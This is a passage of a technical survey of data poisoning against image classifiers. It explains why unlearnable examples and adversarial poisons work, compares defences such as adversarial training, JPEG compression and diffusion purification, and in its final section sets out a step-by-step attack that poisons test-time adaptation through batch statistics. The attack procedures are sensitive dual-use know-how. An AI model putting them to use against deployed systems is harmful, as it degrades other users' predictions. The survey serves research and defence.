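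To test whether a network could learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a trained network assigned it to another class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but had an invisible perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. When all images from the same class were given the same wrong label, the new network reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The visible content would have taught it to call clean dogs cats, so its correct answers must have come from the perturbations.

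In another version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might also contain traces of robust features, and attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to them. The random version is therefore weaker evidence than the fixed one, in which each image's robust features predict the wrong label.

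Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by showing how to construct adversarial examples that exploit errors in one classifier and correspond to nothing in the data. A new network cannot learn to classify real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this counterexample and say that vulnerability can have causes other than non-robust features. A perturbation that fools a network therefore may or may not contain real features, and the only way to find out is by experiment.

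Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets that kept only the features used by one chosen network. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's activations just before the final layer matched those of the training image. When the chosen network was adversarially trained, ordinary training on the new set produced a fairly robust classifier. When it was an ordinary network, the classifier had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. So adversarially trained networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, which supports Fowl and colleagues' explanation of why poisons crafted on an adversarially trained network were almost useless.

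### The same features under the original labels

Class-targeted poisons closely resemble the images in the 44% experiment, except for their labels. Ilyas and colleagues took a dog image perturbed towards "cat" and labelled it "cat", while Fowl and colleagues kept the label "dog". If the perturbation contains real cat features, a network trained on the poison should learn to associate cat features with the label "dog".

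Fowl and colleagues first checked that the poisons had not stopped the network from learning. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Most of the originals had become adversarial examples for the new network, since each lay within 8/255 of an image that the network almost always classified correctly.

As predicted, a network trained on cat pictures perturbed towards "frog" classified clean frog pictures as cats, and it confused the other pairs of classes in the same way. With untargeted poisons, the network's predictions on clean images also closely matched the mixture of wrong classes that the crafting model had assigned to the poisons.

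Fowl and colleagues tested this more directly by relabelling each untargeted poison with the class that the crafting model predicted for it. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when they used the crafting model's full list of probabilities instead of a single label. Part of this gain could have come from the labels themselves, because a model's predictions contain information about its decision boundaries whatever the images are. As a control, they trained on photographs of house numbers labelled with the CIFAR-10 model's predictions. Accuracy was 30.19%, so the labels alone convey some information, but much less than the poisoned images do.

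In a further experiment, they relabelled the class-targeted poisons and removed every picture of a cat. The network still learned to recognise clean cats, although the only images labelled "cat" were aeroplanes perturbed towards that class. It could not recognise frogs, because only the removed cat pictures had been labelled "frog". It tended to classify frogs as trucks, the label now given to pictures of frogs. The network had therefore learned from the visible animals as well as from the perturbations.

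### Shortcuts

Loss-lowering noise needs a different explanation, because it moves an image towards its own label. If it contained real features of that class, training on it should help. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the perturbations work as shortcuts, simple patterns that predict the label in the training set but are absent from clean images. A familiar example of a shortcut is a network recognising cows by the grass behind them.

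Yu and colleagues removed the pictures, kept only the perturbations with their labels, and trained simple models on them. The figures are accuracies on the training data:

| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearnable examples, perturbations only | 100% | 100% |
| Untargeted poisons, perturbations only | 91.5% | 99.9% |
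| Class-targeted poisons, perturbations only | 100% | 100% |

A set of perturbations is linearly separable if a linear model can assign every one to the right label. The perturbations from all four methods were almost linearly separable, although none of the methods was designed to make them so.

To test whether separability is enough by itself, Yu and colleagues made noise without using any images or crafting model. For each class, they placed a cluster of random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, turned every coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch, and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. This took under three seconds on one processor core. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy. Without patches, noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel did little harm once training cropped and flipped the images.

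A meaningless pattern can therefore cause most of the damage. But for class-targeted poisons, linear separability is consistent with both explanations, because frog features that always appear under the label "cat" would also be a simple clue to that label.

Linear separability is not necessary either. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on autoregressive noise, which comes from a fixed rule rather than a crafting model. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned set reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small convolutional network can separate this noise, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that a shortcut must be simple but need not be linear.

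Results also depend on whether researchers test the perturbations alone or the finished images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that a linear network can learn certain poisoned datasets as a whole, and proposes using such a network to detect them, since it fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues report that adversarial poisons are about as hard to separate as clean data, which seems to contradict the 91.5% and 100% in the table. The results may differ because the pictures make the perturbations harder for a linear model to find.

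### Lower mutual information

Zhu and colleagues raise another objection to the shortcut account. A linear classifier should learn a linear shortcut as easily as a deep network does. Yet linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks fell to around 10%. However, linear classifiers do poorly on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning, so their accuracy had much less room to fall.

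Their own explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

I(A, B) = average over (a, b) of log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent, and ln 2, or 0.69, for two fair coins that always land the same way. Zhu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a network's internal features for clean images and for their poisoned versions. The estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for unlearnable examples and 0.587 for adversarial poisons. Across the methods they compared, larger drops in mutual information generally went with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

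This account also explains the effect of depth. A linear classifier's features are the pixels, which a small perturbation budget can barely change, whereas a deep network amplifies small changes from layer to layer. In the experiments, deeper networks lost more mutual information and more accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then derived an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the features of poisoned images in the same class become more alike. They used this to design an attack, MI-UE, which had the lowest mutual information (0.497) and did the most damage of the methods they compared. Its success is the best evidence for their account, although giving all the images in a class nearly identical features is also an effective way to create a shortcut.

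Mutual information is only an approximate measure of damage. Adversarial poisons did more damage than autoregressive noise, even though their mutual information was higher. Mutual information also measures how far the two sets of features have diverged, not what the network learned instead, so it can't distinguish wrong-class features from shortcuts.

### Induced linearity

Liu and colleagues argue that poisoned data makes a deep network behave more like a linear one, which limits what it can learn from the pictures. Their method, PIL, trains a linear classifier f on clean images and then looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

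0.9 · cross-entropy(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

The first term makes δ alone a strong clue to the label. The second term makes the linear classifier as unsure as possible about the image x − δ, using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The owner publishes x − δ, so a network can learn to read the label from the subtracted pattern. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on such images reached only 2.11% accuracy. The model used to craft the noise was linear, so the noise cannot depend on features that only a deep network would find.

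Liu and colleagues also moved perturbations onto randomly chosen clean test images. The PIL-trained network gave the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, regardless of what the picture showed. They list unlearnable examples and autoregressive noise among the other methods with high accuracy in this test, but not class-targeted poisons. This is strong evidence that some poisoned networks classify images by the noise and make little use of the picture.

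The evidence for linearity is weaker. Liu and colleagues use the accuracy lost under FGSM as a proxy for linearity, reasoning that FGSM works best on linear functions. They compared networks trained with half of the images poisoned to networks trained only on clean images. With an FGSM perturbation of 1/255, every poisoning method increased the accuracy loss, by between 9.6 points for SEP and 25.4 points for class-targeted poisons.

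But FGSM also works better when a function is steeper. Adversarial training makes the loss more linear but improves accuracy under FGSM. A larger drop under FGSM may therefore mean only that the network has become more sensitive. SEP also had the smallest extra drop at 1/255, although it was the most damaging method in Liu and colleagues' ranking. PIL shows that linear crafting models are sufficient, but not that linearity ruins the trained network.

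### Catastrophic overfitting as a weak trigger

Shortcuts may also explain catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats backdoors, unlearnable data and catastrophic overfitting as one failure, in which a network relies too heavily on a trigger-like pattern. After the collapse, the network uses the FGSM perturbation as a clue to the label, so the perturbation acts like noise that lowers the loss.

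If this is right, FGSM perturbations for the same class should share a common pattern. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from that average. With this term, a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 16/255 finished training with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, instead of zero.

Collapsed networks also contained weights far from the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse, so Zhao and colleagues tried the same penalty on unlearnable data with one pattern per class:

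| Budget of the unlearnable noise | Ordinary training | With the outlier penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

The shared remedy suggests a common mechanism for weak patterns, but its partial failure at 8/255 suggests that the similarity has limits. Zhao and colleagues propose that a network can link a strong pattern to its label without unusual weights. They also use pattern strength to explain why collapsed networks still recognise most clean images while networks trained on unlearnable data do not. When they weakened the unlearnable noise enough, clean accuracy returned to nearly normal.

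Zhao and colleagues observed that the FGSM perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. This overlap is difficult to reconcile with the account above, because unlearnable noise is usually easy to separate by class. They say that the class-specific trigger is only a small part of each perturbation after the collapse, which would explain the overlap but also makes the trigger harder to verify.

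### Tests that separate the explanations

Wrong-class features best explain class-targeted poisons, while shortcuts best explain loss-lowering noise. The two explanations predict different accuracies. A network that relies on a missing shortcut has to guess or use whatever else it has learned, so it should score about 10% or somewhat more on CIFAR-10. A network that has learned to label cat features "dog" should be systematically wrong and can score below 10%. In the original experiments, accuracy fell below 10% with Fowl and colleagues' poisons, but not with unlearnable examples or the synthetic noise.

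Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for useful features inside poisoned networks. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. In a separate test, they trained a linear model on the poisoned images, removed from every image the ten directions that this model used, and trained a new network on what remained:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Unlearnable examples | Class-targeted poisons |
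|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.56% | 7.96% |
| New last layer on the poisoned network | 39.56% | 69.99% |
| New network after removing ten directions | 65.17% | 14.74% |

A new last layer on an untrained network gave 35.97% accuracy, so the network trained on unlearnable examples had learned almost nothing useful. The network trained on class-targeted poisons had learned many useful features but attached them to the wrong labels. Removing linear directions, by contrast, helped far more with unlearnable examples than with class-targeted poisons.

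Neither test is conclusive alone. Autoregressive noise contains no real features, but it still worked after linear directions were removed, and a network trained on it reached 58.73% accuracy when given a new last layer. That figure came from early in training, before the noise had overwritten the useful features. With class-targeted poisons, the features kept improving until the end of training.

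The two kinds of poison differ even more in how they respond to random noise. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to unlearnable images with individual perturbations, accuracy rose from 13.58% to 94.22%. When Fowl and colleagues added it to class-targeted poisons, accuracy was still only 6.55%. The two groups trained their networks differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measured how much training continues on poisoned data. For each layer, they searched for the small change in weights that altered the training loss most, and counted parameters as learnable if the effect exceeded a threshold. On a ResNet-18, unlearnable examples left 0.187 times as many learnable parameters as clean training, while class-targeted poisons left 1.639 times as many. Ye and colleagues conclude that a network trained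 on class-targeted poisons keeps learning, but learns the wrong features. The order reversed on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, where the ratios were 1.573 for unlearnable examples and 0.584 for class-targeted poisons. The contrast between the two kinds of noise may therefore depend partly on the architecture.

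## What undoes the training-time attacks

Most of the poisoning results so far assume that whoever collects the images trains on them in the ordinary way. A collector who suspects protective noise can clean the images first or change the training. Several of these remedies work, though some only against noise that lowers the loss and others mainly against noise that raises it.

### Training on the worst nearby image

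Adversarial training was the first remedy to recover most of the lost accuracy. Let x be a clean image and δ the owner's noise, with no pixel changed by more than ε. The collector sees only x + δ. If the collector trains adversarially with a budget of at least ε, training lowers the loss on the worst image within that distance of x + δ. The clean image also lies within that distance, because subtracting δ is an allowed change, so

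loss(θ, x, y) ≤ max over allowed δ′ of loss(θ, x + δ + δ′, y)

A network with a low loss on the right-hand side must also do well on the clean image, even though it was never trained on that image. Tao and colleagues argued for this defence in 2021, and Fowl and colleagues tested it and six others on their own class-targeted poisons. Without a defence, a ResNet-18 trained on these poisons reached 7.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

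| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Private training (clipped gradients with added noise) | 24.61% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% |
| CutMix (pastes patches from other images) | 10.09% |
| Cutout (removes patches) | 8.11% |
| Random noise | 6.55% |

Private training limits the influence of any single image. That probably helps little here because every image in a class carries features of the same wrong class.

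Training on clean data gives 94.56% accuracy, so adversarial training still leaves accuracy more than 11 points lower. Fowl and colleagues add that it takes a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy much more on large datasets. For a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet, it lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

The price is much lower with a smaller training budget. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, varied that budget on CIFAR-10 while keeping the owner's noise at 8/255:

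| Training budget | Clean images | Unlearnable examples | Class-targeted poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| 1/255 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| 3/255 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| 4/255 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

A budget of 1/255 almost completely undid the class-targeted poisons, even though the clean images could lie well outside the region that training covered at that budget. Satisfying the inequality is therefore sufficient for the defence to work, but not necessary. The wrong-class features in these poisons are probably so fragile that even a tiny adversarial change makes them unreliable. Undoing loss-lowering noise took a budget about three times as large.

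On 100 ImageNet classes, with the smallest budget, accuracy recovered to about 75% under both kinds of noise, compared with 80.7% for ordinary training on clean images. The collector loses five or six points, far less than the drop Fowl and colleagues cite.

### Compression

Later remedies often avoid adversarial training altogether. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, compared seven defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. These are six of them:

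| Remedy | Unlearnable examples | Class-targeted poisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.1% | 21.0% |
| JPEG compression | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| Augmentation chosen to raise the loss | 82.1% | 66.5% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Random matrix transformation | 19.5% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial training | 69.7% | 82.8% |

Greyscale conversion and JPEG belong to image shortcut squeezing, a set of simple compressions that Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed in 2023. Greyscale conversion combines the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one. If it takes a simple average, a pattern that raises red by eight levels and lowers blue by eight disappears. The conversion works only against noise that depends on colour, and the features in class-targeted poisons evidently survive it.

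Even for unlearnable examples, greyscale is unreliable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, recovered only 19.5% with it, compared with 89.1% in the table. The same crafting method may produce mostly coloured patterns in one implementation and patterns of light and dark in another, but neither group tested this.

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and it counters both kinds of noise. In tests by Yu and colleagues, training on compressed unlearnable examples gave 85.6% accuracy, and training on compressed class-targeted poisons gave 85.0%. Clean images with the same compression gave 85.5%, so JPEG had removed practically the whole effect of the noise. Accuracy was still about nine points lower than with ordinary training because compression also discards real detail.

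A collector with a small set of clean labelled images can try several remedies and keep the one that gives the best accuracy, without knowing which noise the owner used.

### Augmentation that raises the loss

UEraser, a 2023 method by Qin, Gao and colleagues, uses loss maximisation against the poisons. It makes several randomly distorted copies of each training image and trains on the copy with the highest cross-entropy loss. A copy that keeps the shortcut intact still has a low loss, so this selection favours distortions that break the shortcut. After an initial phase, the method makes only one copy of each image to save time.

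In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) measured 83.9% accuracy for UEraser on unlearnable examples and 88.4% on class-targeted poisons. They say UEraser lengthens CIFAR-10 training from 30 to 200 epochs. Their own method uses gradients to search among up to 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, for combinations that raise the loss of a model already trained on the protected images.

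On unlearnable examples, the gradient search reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for random choices from the same operations. But the combinations it found were specific to one shortcut. On autoregressive noise, the same combinations reached only 22.1%, while random choices reached 48.0%. UEraser's three fixed operations beat both methods on five of the six kinds of noise tested.

How well augmentation works also depends on the dataset. On 100 ImageNet classes, Yu and colleagues used this type of defence to recover 71.4% accuracy from class-targeted poisons, but only 3.8% from unlearnable examples.

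### Purification with generative models

A diffusion model can purify an image by adding random noise and then removing it to reconstruct a natural-looking picture, which also removes much of the owner's pattern. AVATAR, one such method, recovered 89.5% accuracy from unlearnable examples and 89.1% from class-targeted poisons in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. However, its diffusion model was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and a collector who already had those would have little need for the protected ones.

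Yu and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder on the protected images alone. This network compresses each image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. A penalty keeps the distribution of each number in the code close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much information the code can carry.

Their theory explains why this limit affects protective noise so strongly. Take a feature of two equally common classes, and let r be half the distance between the class averages, divided by the spread within each class. After rescaling, the feature's divergence from the bell curve lies between

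½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²)

A weak clue with r = 0.5 has a divergence of at most 0.11, while a strong one with r = 10 has at least 1.61. A tight limit on divergence therefore distorts the strong clue far more. Owners need strong clues to make a network rely on them instead of the picture, so the autoencoder is worst at preserving the noise that is effective.

The full method first estimates the noise under a tight limit and subtracts it. It then repeats this with a looser limit and keeps the final reconstruction. Accuracy rose to 91.4% for unlearnable examples and 90.5% for class-targeted poisons, compared with 93.3% for clean images after the same treatment. The autoencoder could not isolate the class-targeted noise as a separate pattern, but its reconstructions removed most of the noise's effect.

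### Starting from a pretrained network

Many engineers start with a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, took a pretrained ResNet-18, froze the first two of its four main blocks and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10 images. With unlearnable examples, accuracy on clean test images was 64.9%, up from 18.5% when they trained the whole network from scratch. With autoregressive noise, it rose from 13.9% to 79.3%. Clean training images gave 90.5%.

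The frozen layers respond mainly to the broad patterns of natural images, while much of the noise consists of finer detail. In these layers, a clean image and its protected version had almost identical features, with a cosine similarity above 0.98, so little of the noise reached the layers still being trained. The comparison did not include adversarial poisons, whose wrong-class features might pass through more easily.

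Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, also found that the early layers matter most. They copied two blocks from a network trained on clean data into a new one and froze them. Copying the first two blocks protected the new network better than copying the last two.

They also observed that a ResNet-18 learned real image content for about three epochs before the noise began to dominate training. Their remedy detects when the features of each class suddenly cluster, a sign that the network is learning the shortcut. It then restores an earlier copy of the network and slows learning, starting with the early layers.

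Some collectors may not need to counter the noise. Ye and colleagues trained networks on several tasks at once and found that loss-lowering, autoregressive and one-pixel noise, all designed to prevent classification, did little harm to tasks such as segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. Owners rarely know which task someone will use their published pictures for.

### Noise built to survive the remedies

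Fu and colleagues designed robust unlearnable examples to withstand adversarial training. They include the collector's attack in the crafting objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over δ of max over δ′ of loss(θ, x + δ + δ′, y) ]

Here δ is the owner's noise and δ′ is the change that adversarial training will make. The owner's budget must be larger than the collector's, since otherwise δ′ could cancel δ completely. With a budget of 8/255 for the noise and 4/255 for the simulated attack, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% on the original unlearnable examples. The protection did not extend to every architecture. A DenseNet-121 still reached 81.5%, close to its 83.3% on clean images.

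This resistance has several costs:

- Each update of the noise requires a complete PGD attack on several transformed copies of the image. With ten updates, ten copies and ten attack steps, a single batch would need more than 1,000 gradient computations. When Fu and colleagues left out the transformations, adversarial training recovered about 89%.
- The noise protects less well against ordinary training, where accuracy was 27.1% instead of 13.2%.
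- A collector can use a larger budget. Yu and colleagues trained adversarially at 8/255 and recovered about 86%, as the inequality would suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recovered only 59.1%, so the result also depends on how the collector runs the training.

JPEG compression undid most of the remaining protection, raising accuracy to 81.0% in one comparison and 84.4% in the other. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel of each image by far more than the usual budget allows. Adversarial training reached only 9.5% accuracy against it, but JPEG compression also undid most of this protection, raising accuracy to 77.3%.

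DUNE, a 2026 attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines two kinds of noise. One is a class-targeted PGD perturbation of up to 8/255, computed on five crafting models. The other shifts the red, green and blue values of every image in a class by fixed amounts. Measures of visual similarity limit the colour shift, but the 8/255 budget does not, so the clean image may lie outside the region that adversarial training covers. A uniform shift also contains no fine detail for JPEG compression to discard.

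Averaged over ordinary training and seven defences, accuracy was 23.3% with DUNE, 61.7% with class-targeted poisons and 63.0% with unlearnable examples. DUNE's advantage comes partly from allowing larger changes to the image. Crafting with DUNE took about 1.3 hours for CIFAR-10 and 8.9 hours for 20,000 ImageNet pictures, excluding time to train the crafting models.

The same experiments include partial remedies for DUNE. Purification with a diffusion model recovered 57.5%, and normalising each image's colour channels before JPEG compression recovered 68.0%.

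Noise aimed at pretrained networks faces a similar difficulty, because an owner cannot know which weights a collector will choose. Wang, Ni and colleagues could hold accuracy to about 28% when they computed noise on the same pretrained weights that the collector later used, but accuracy rose to 45% or more with other pretrained weights. They propose Shallow Semantic Camouflage, which makes the noise resemble natural images in the early layers so that it passes through them.

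### Mixtures with clean data

A collector may also have some images that nobody has altered. Fowl and colleagues trained networks on various shares of clean data, with and without poisoned versions of the rest:

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
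| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, adding 45,000 poisoned ones raised accuracy by three points. When the share of clean images was higher, the poisoned ones lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Poisoning therefore removes most of the altered images' value for training but does little harm to a model that also has clean ones. This limits what one person can achieve by protecting a few pictures of common objects. Protection worked better in the earlier face experiments because every training photograph of the protected people carried the noise.

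Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. A network trained only on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half as ordinary unlearnable examples raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with their noise lowered accuracy to 69.68%. Their method moves images from different classes closer together in a network's feature space, which seems to blur distinctions the network would learn from the clean images. A collector who can identify the altered half can still discard it and return to 91.16%.

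### Guarantees, and noise that owners cannot revise

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof for their noise. It concerns the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

average over x of [ 1 − max over classes c of p(c | x) ]

If images with certain features show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, even the best classifier is wrong on 30% of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of images with similar ResNet-18 features. They use projected gradient steps to raise the estimated error, and prove that if the steps are small enough, it does not end lower than it started. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

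The guarantee applies to the estimate of the Bayes error, which may be far from the true value. The bound on the difference between the two contains a term proportional to 1/(√n · σ^(d/2)), where n is the number of images, σ the width of the neighbourhood used for comparison and d the number of features. With σ = 0.5 and only 20 features, offsetting the σ^(d/2) factor takes about a million times as many images. A ResNet-18 has hundreds of features, so it would need far more at the same σ.

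A more basic problem is that the Bayes error of the published images does not limit accuracy on clean ones. Networks fitted 99.99% of the original adversarial poisons and still failed on clean images, so images can be both easy to classify and well protected. The reverse also happens, as when adversarial training on Zhang and colleagues' noise raised clean accuracy from 28.1% to 74.5%.

Wang, Ni and colleagues mention another approach, which certifies an upper limit on test accuracy by smoothing over a model's parameters. But no certificate could cover every possible way of learning, because people can still recognise the protected pictures. The pixels still contain the information about what the pictures show, and an owner can only make it harder for particular training methods to use.

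The owner also has to choose the noise before knowing which methods a collector will try. Fu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both point out that owners cannot change images they have already released. Owners can add stronger noise to new photographs, but anyone who saved the old ones can wait for a better method. Ordinary training on the unlearnable examples of 2021 gave a network about 20% accuracy, but by 2024 a collector could purify the same kind of images and train a network to 91%.

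## 2023: poisoning models that keep learning while in use

A model that keeps learning while in use updates on inputs as they arrive, whoever sent them, and has to answer immediately. This leaves no time to clean the data, as there is when someone collects training images in advance. In 2023, two groups showed that an attacker who supplies some of the inputs can make the model fail on other people's inputs.

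### How a deployed model adapts

Classifiers lose accuracy when the images they receive differ from their training images, for example because of fog or a worse camera. Test-time adaptation (TTA) is meant to recover that accuracy using only the trained model and the unlabelled images it has to classify. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the standard test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity.

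Most TTA methods work on a network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an activation x, one of the intermediate numbers inside the network, and computes

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation, and γ and β are two learned weights. Normally the network uses the μ and σ computed during training. If fog makes every picture paler, the activations shift and the old values no longer centre them. The simplest form of TTA recomputes μ and σ from the current batch of inputs, which requires no labels or gradients.

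Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step that makes the network's predictions more confident. They measure confidence by entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The chicken picture's probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.81. If the network gave one class a probability of 0.98 and split the rest evenly, the entropy would be 0.11. After each batch, TENT takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and the rest stay fixed. The method relies on the observation that confident predictions are more often correct. On a single picture, the network could lower the entropy just by moving all the probability to whichever class was already most likely, so TENT uses whole batches that share the same γ and β.

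On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a network without adaptation misclassified 40.8% of images. New values of μ and σ alone cut the error to 17.3%, and TENT cut it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the new values. Adaptation can also increase the error without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues applied TENT to a network trained on MNIST digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

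### How one user's picture affects another's

A fixed network classifies each picture separately, but when a network recomputes μ and σ from the batch, its prediction for one picture also depends on every other picture in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains 200 pictures, each producing one activation. Across the 190 benign pictures, the activations have mean 0 and variance 1, so normalising with those statistics would leave a benign activation of 1 unchanged if we ignore γ and β. An attacker supplies the other ten pictures and drives their activations to 10. The batch mean is then 100/200, or 0.5. The average square is (190 × 1 + 10 × 100)/200, or 5.95, so the variance is 5.70 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. The layer now turns the benign activation of 1 into (1 − 0.5)/2.4, or about 0.2.

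Most of this damage comes from the larger standard deviation. The gap between two benign activations of 1 and −1 shrinks from 2 to 0.84, so later layers receive a much weaker signal. A deep network repeats the process in every normalisation layer, and the distortion can grow from layer to layer.

The entropy step gives attackers a second route, because malicious pictures change γ and β and those changes persist after the batch. In TENT's default form, this step comes after the predictions, so it affects only later batches.

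### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, built an attack on the first route. The attacker perturbs some pictures in a batch to raise the cross-entropy loss of everyone else's:

max over the malicious pictures of Σ loss(θ\*, x, y), summed over the benign (x, y) in the batch

The adapted network θ\* contains the μ and σ of the whole batch and the γ and β produced by the adaptation step. This is the two-level objective of training-time poisoning, except that training consists of one small update on one batch.

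Wu and colleagues simplified it further by treating γ and β as unchanged. The attacker then has to account only for μ and σ, which are simple formulas of the pictures in the batch, so backpropagation can pass straight through them. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Put the malicious pictures into the batch with the benign ones.
2. Run the network, computing μ and σ in every layer from the full batch.
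3. Compute the loss on the benign pictures, and move each pixel of the malicious ones by 1/255 in the direction that raises it.

This is PGD, except that the loss is measured on pictures the attacker doesn't change. Wu and colleagues ran 500 steps. Restoring the skipped update usually changed success rates by less than one percentage point and made the attack take about ten times as long. The shortcut works less well when the adaptation step is large. With a learning rate five times higher, the success rate of five malicious pictures against TENT on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0%.

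The same procedure can target one benign picture by lowering its loss on a chosen wrong label. The table gives results for both goals at medium severity, with 200 pictures per batch. "Statistics" means that the network recomputed only μ and σ:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Targeted success, statistics | Targeted success, TENT | Added error on benign pictures, statistics | Added error on benign pictures, TENT |
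|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 9.4 points | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 17.3 points | 16.5 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 46.8% | 26.4% | 7.2 points | 7.3 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 13.4 points | 12.6 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 23.9 points | 21.1 points |
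| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 9.5 points | 8.9 points |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 19.2 points | 16.8 points |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 31.2 points | 29.6 points |

Only the last two columns come from maximising cross-entropy. The near-perfect targeted rates are easier to achieve, because all the malicious pictures are used against a single victim. With recomputed statistics, the untargeted attack still raised the error on ImageNet-C from 47.8% to 79.0% with only 20 malicious pictures in 200.

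The share of malicious pictures in a batch matters more than their number. With one malicious picture in a batch of ten, the attack succeeded against its target 60.8% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and every time on ImageNet-C.

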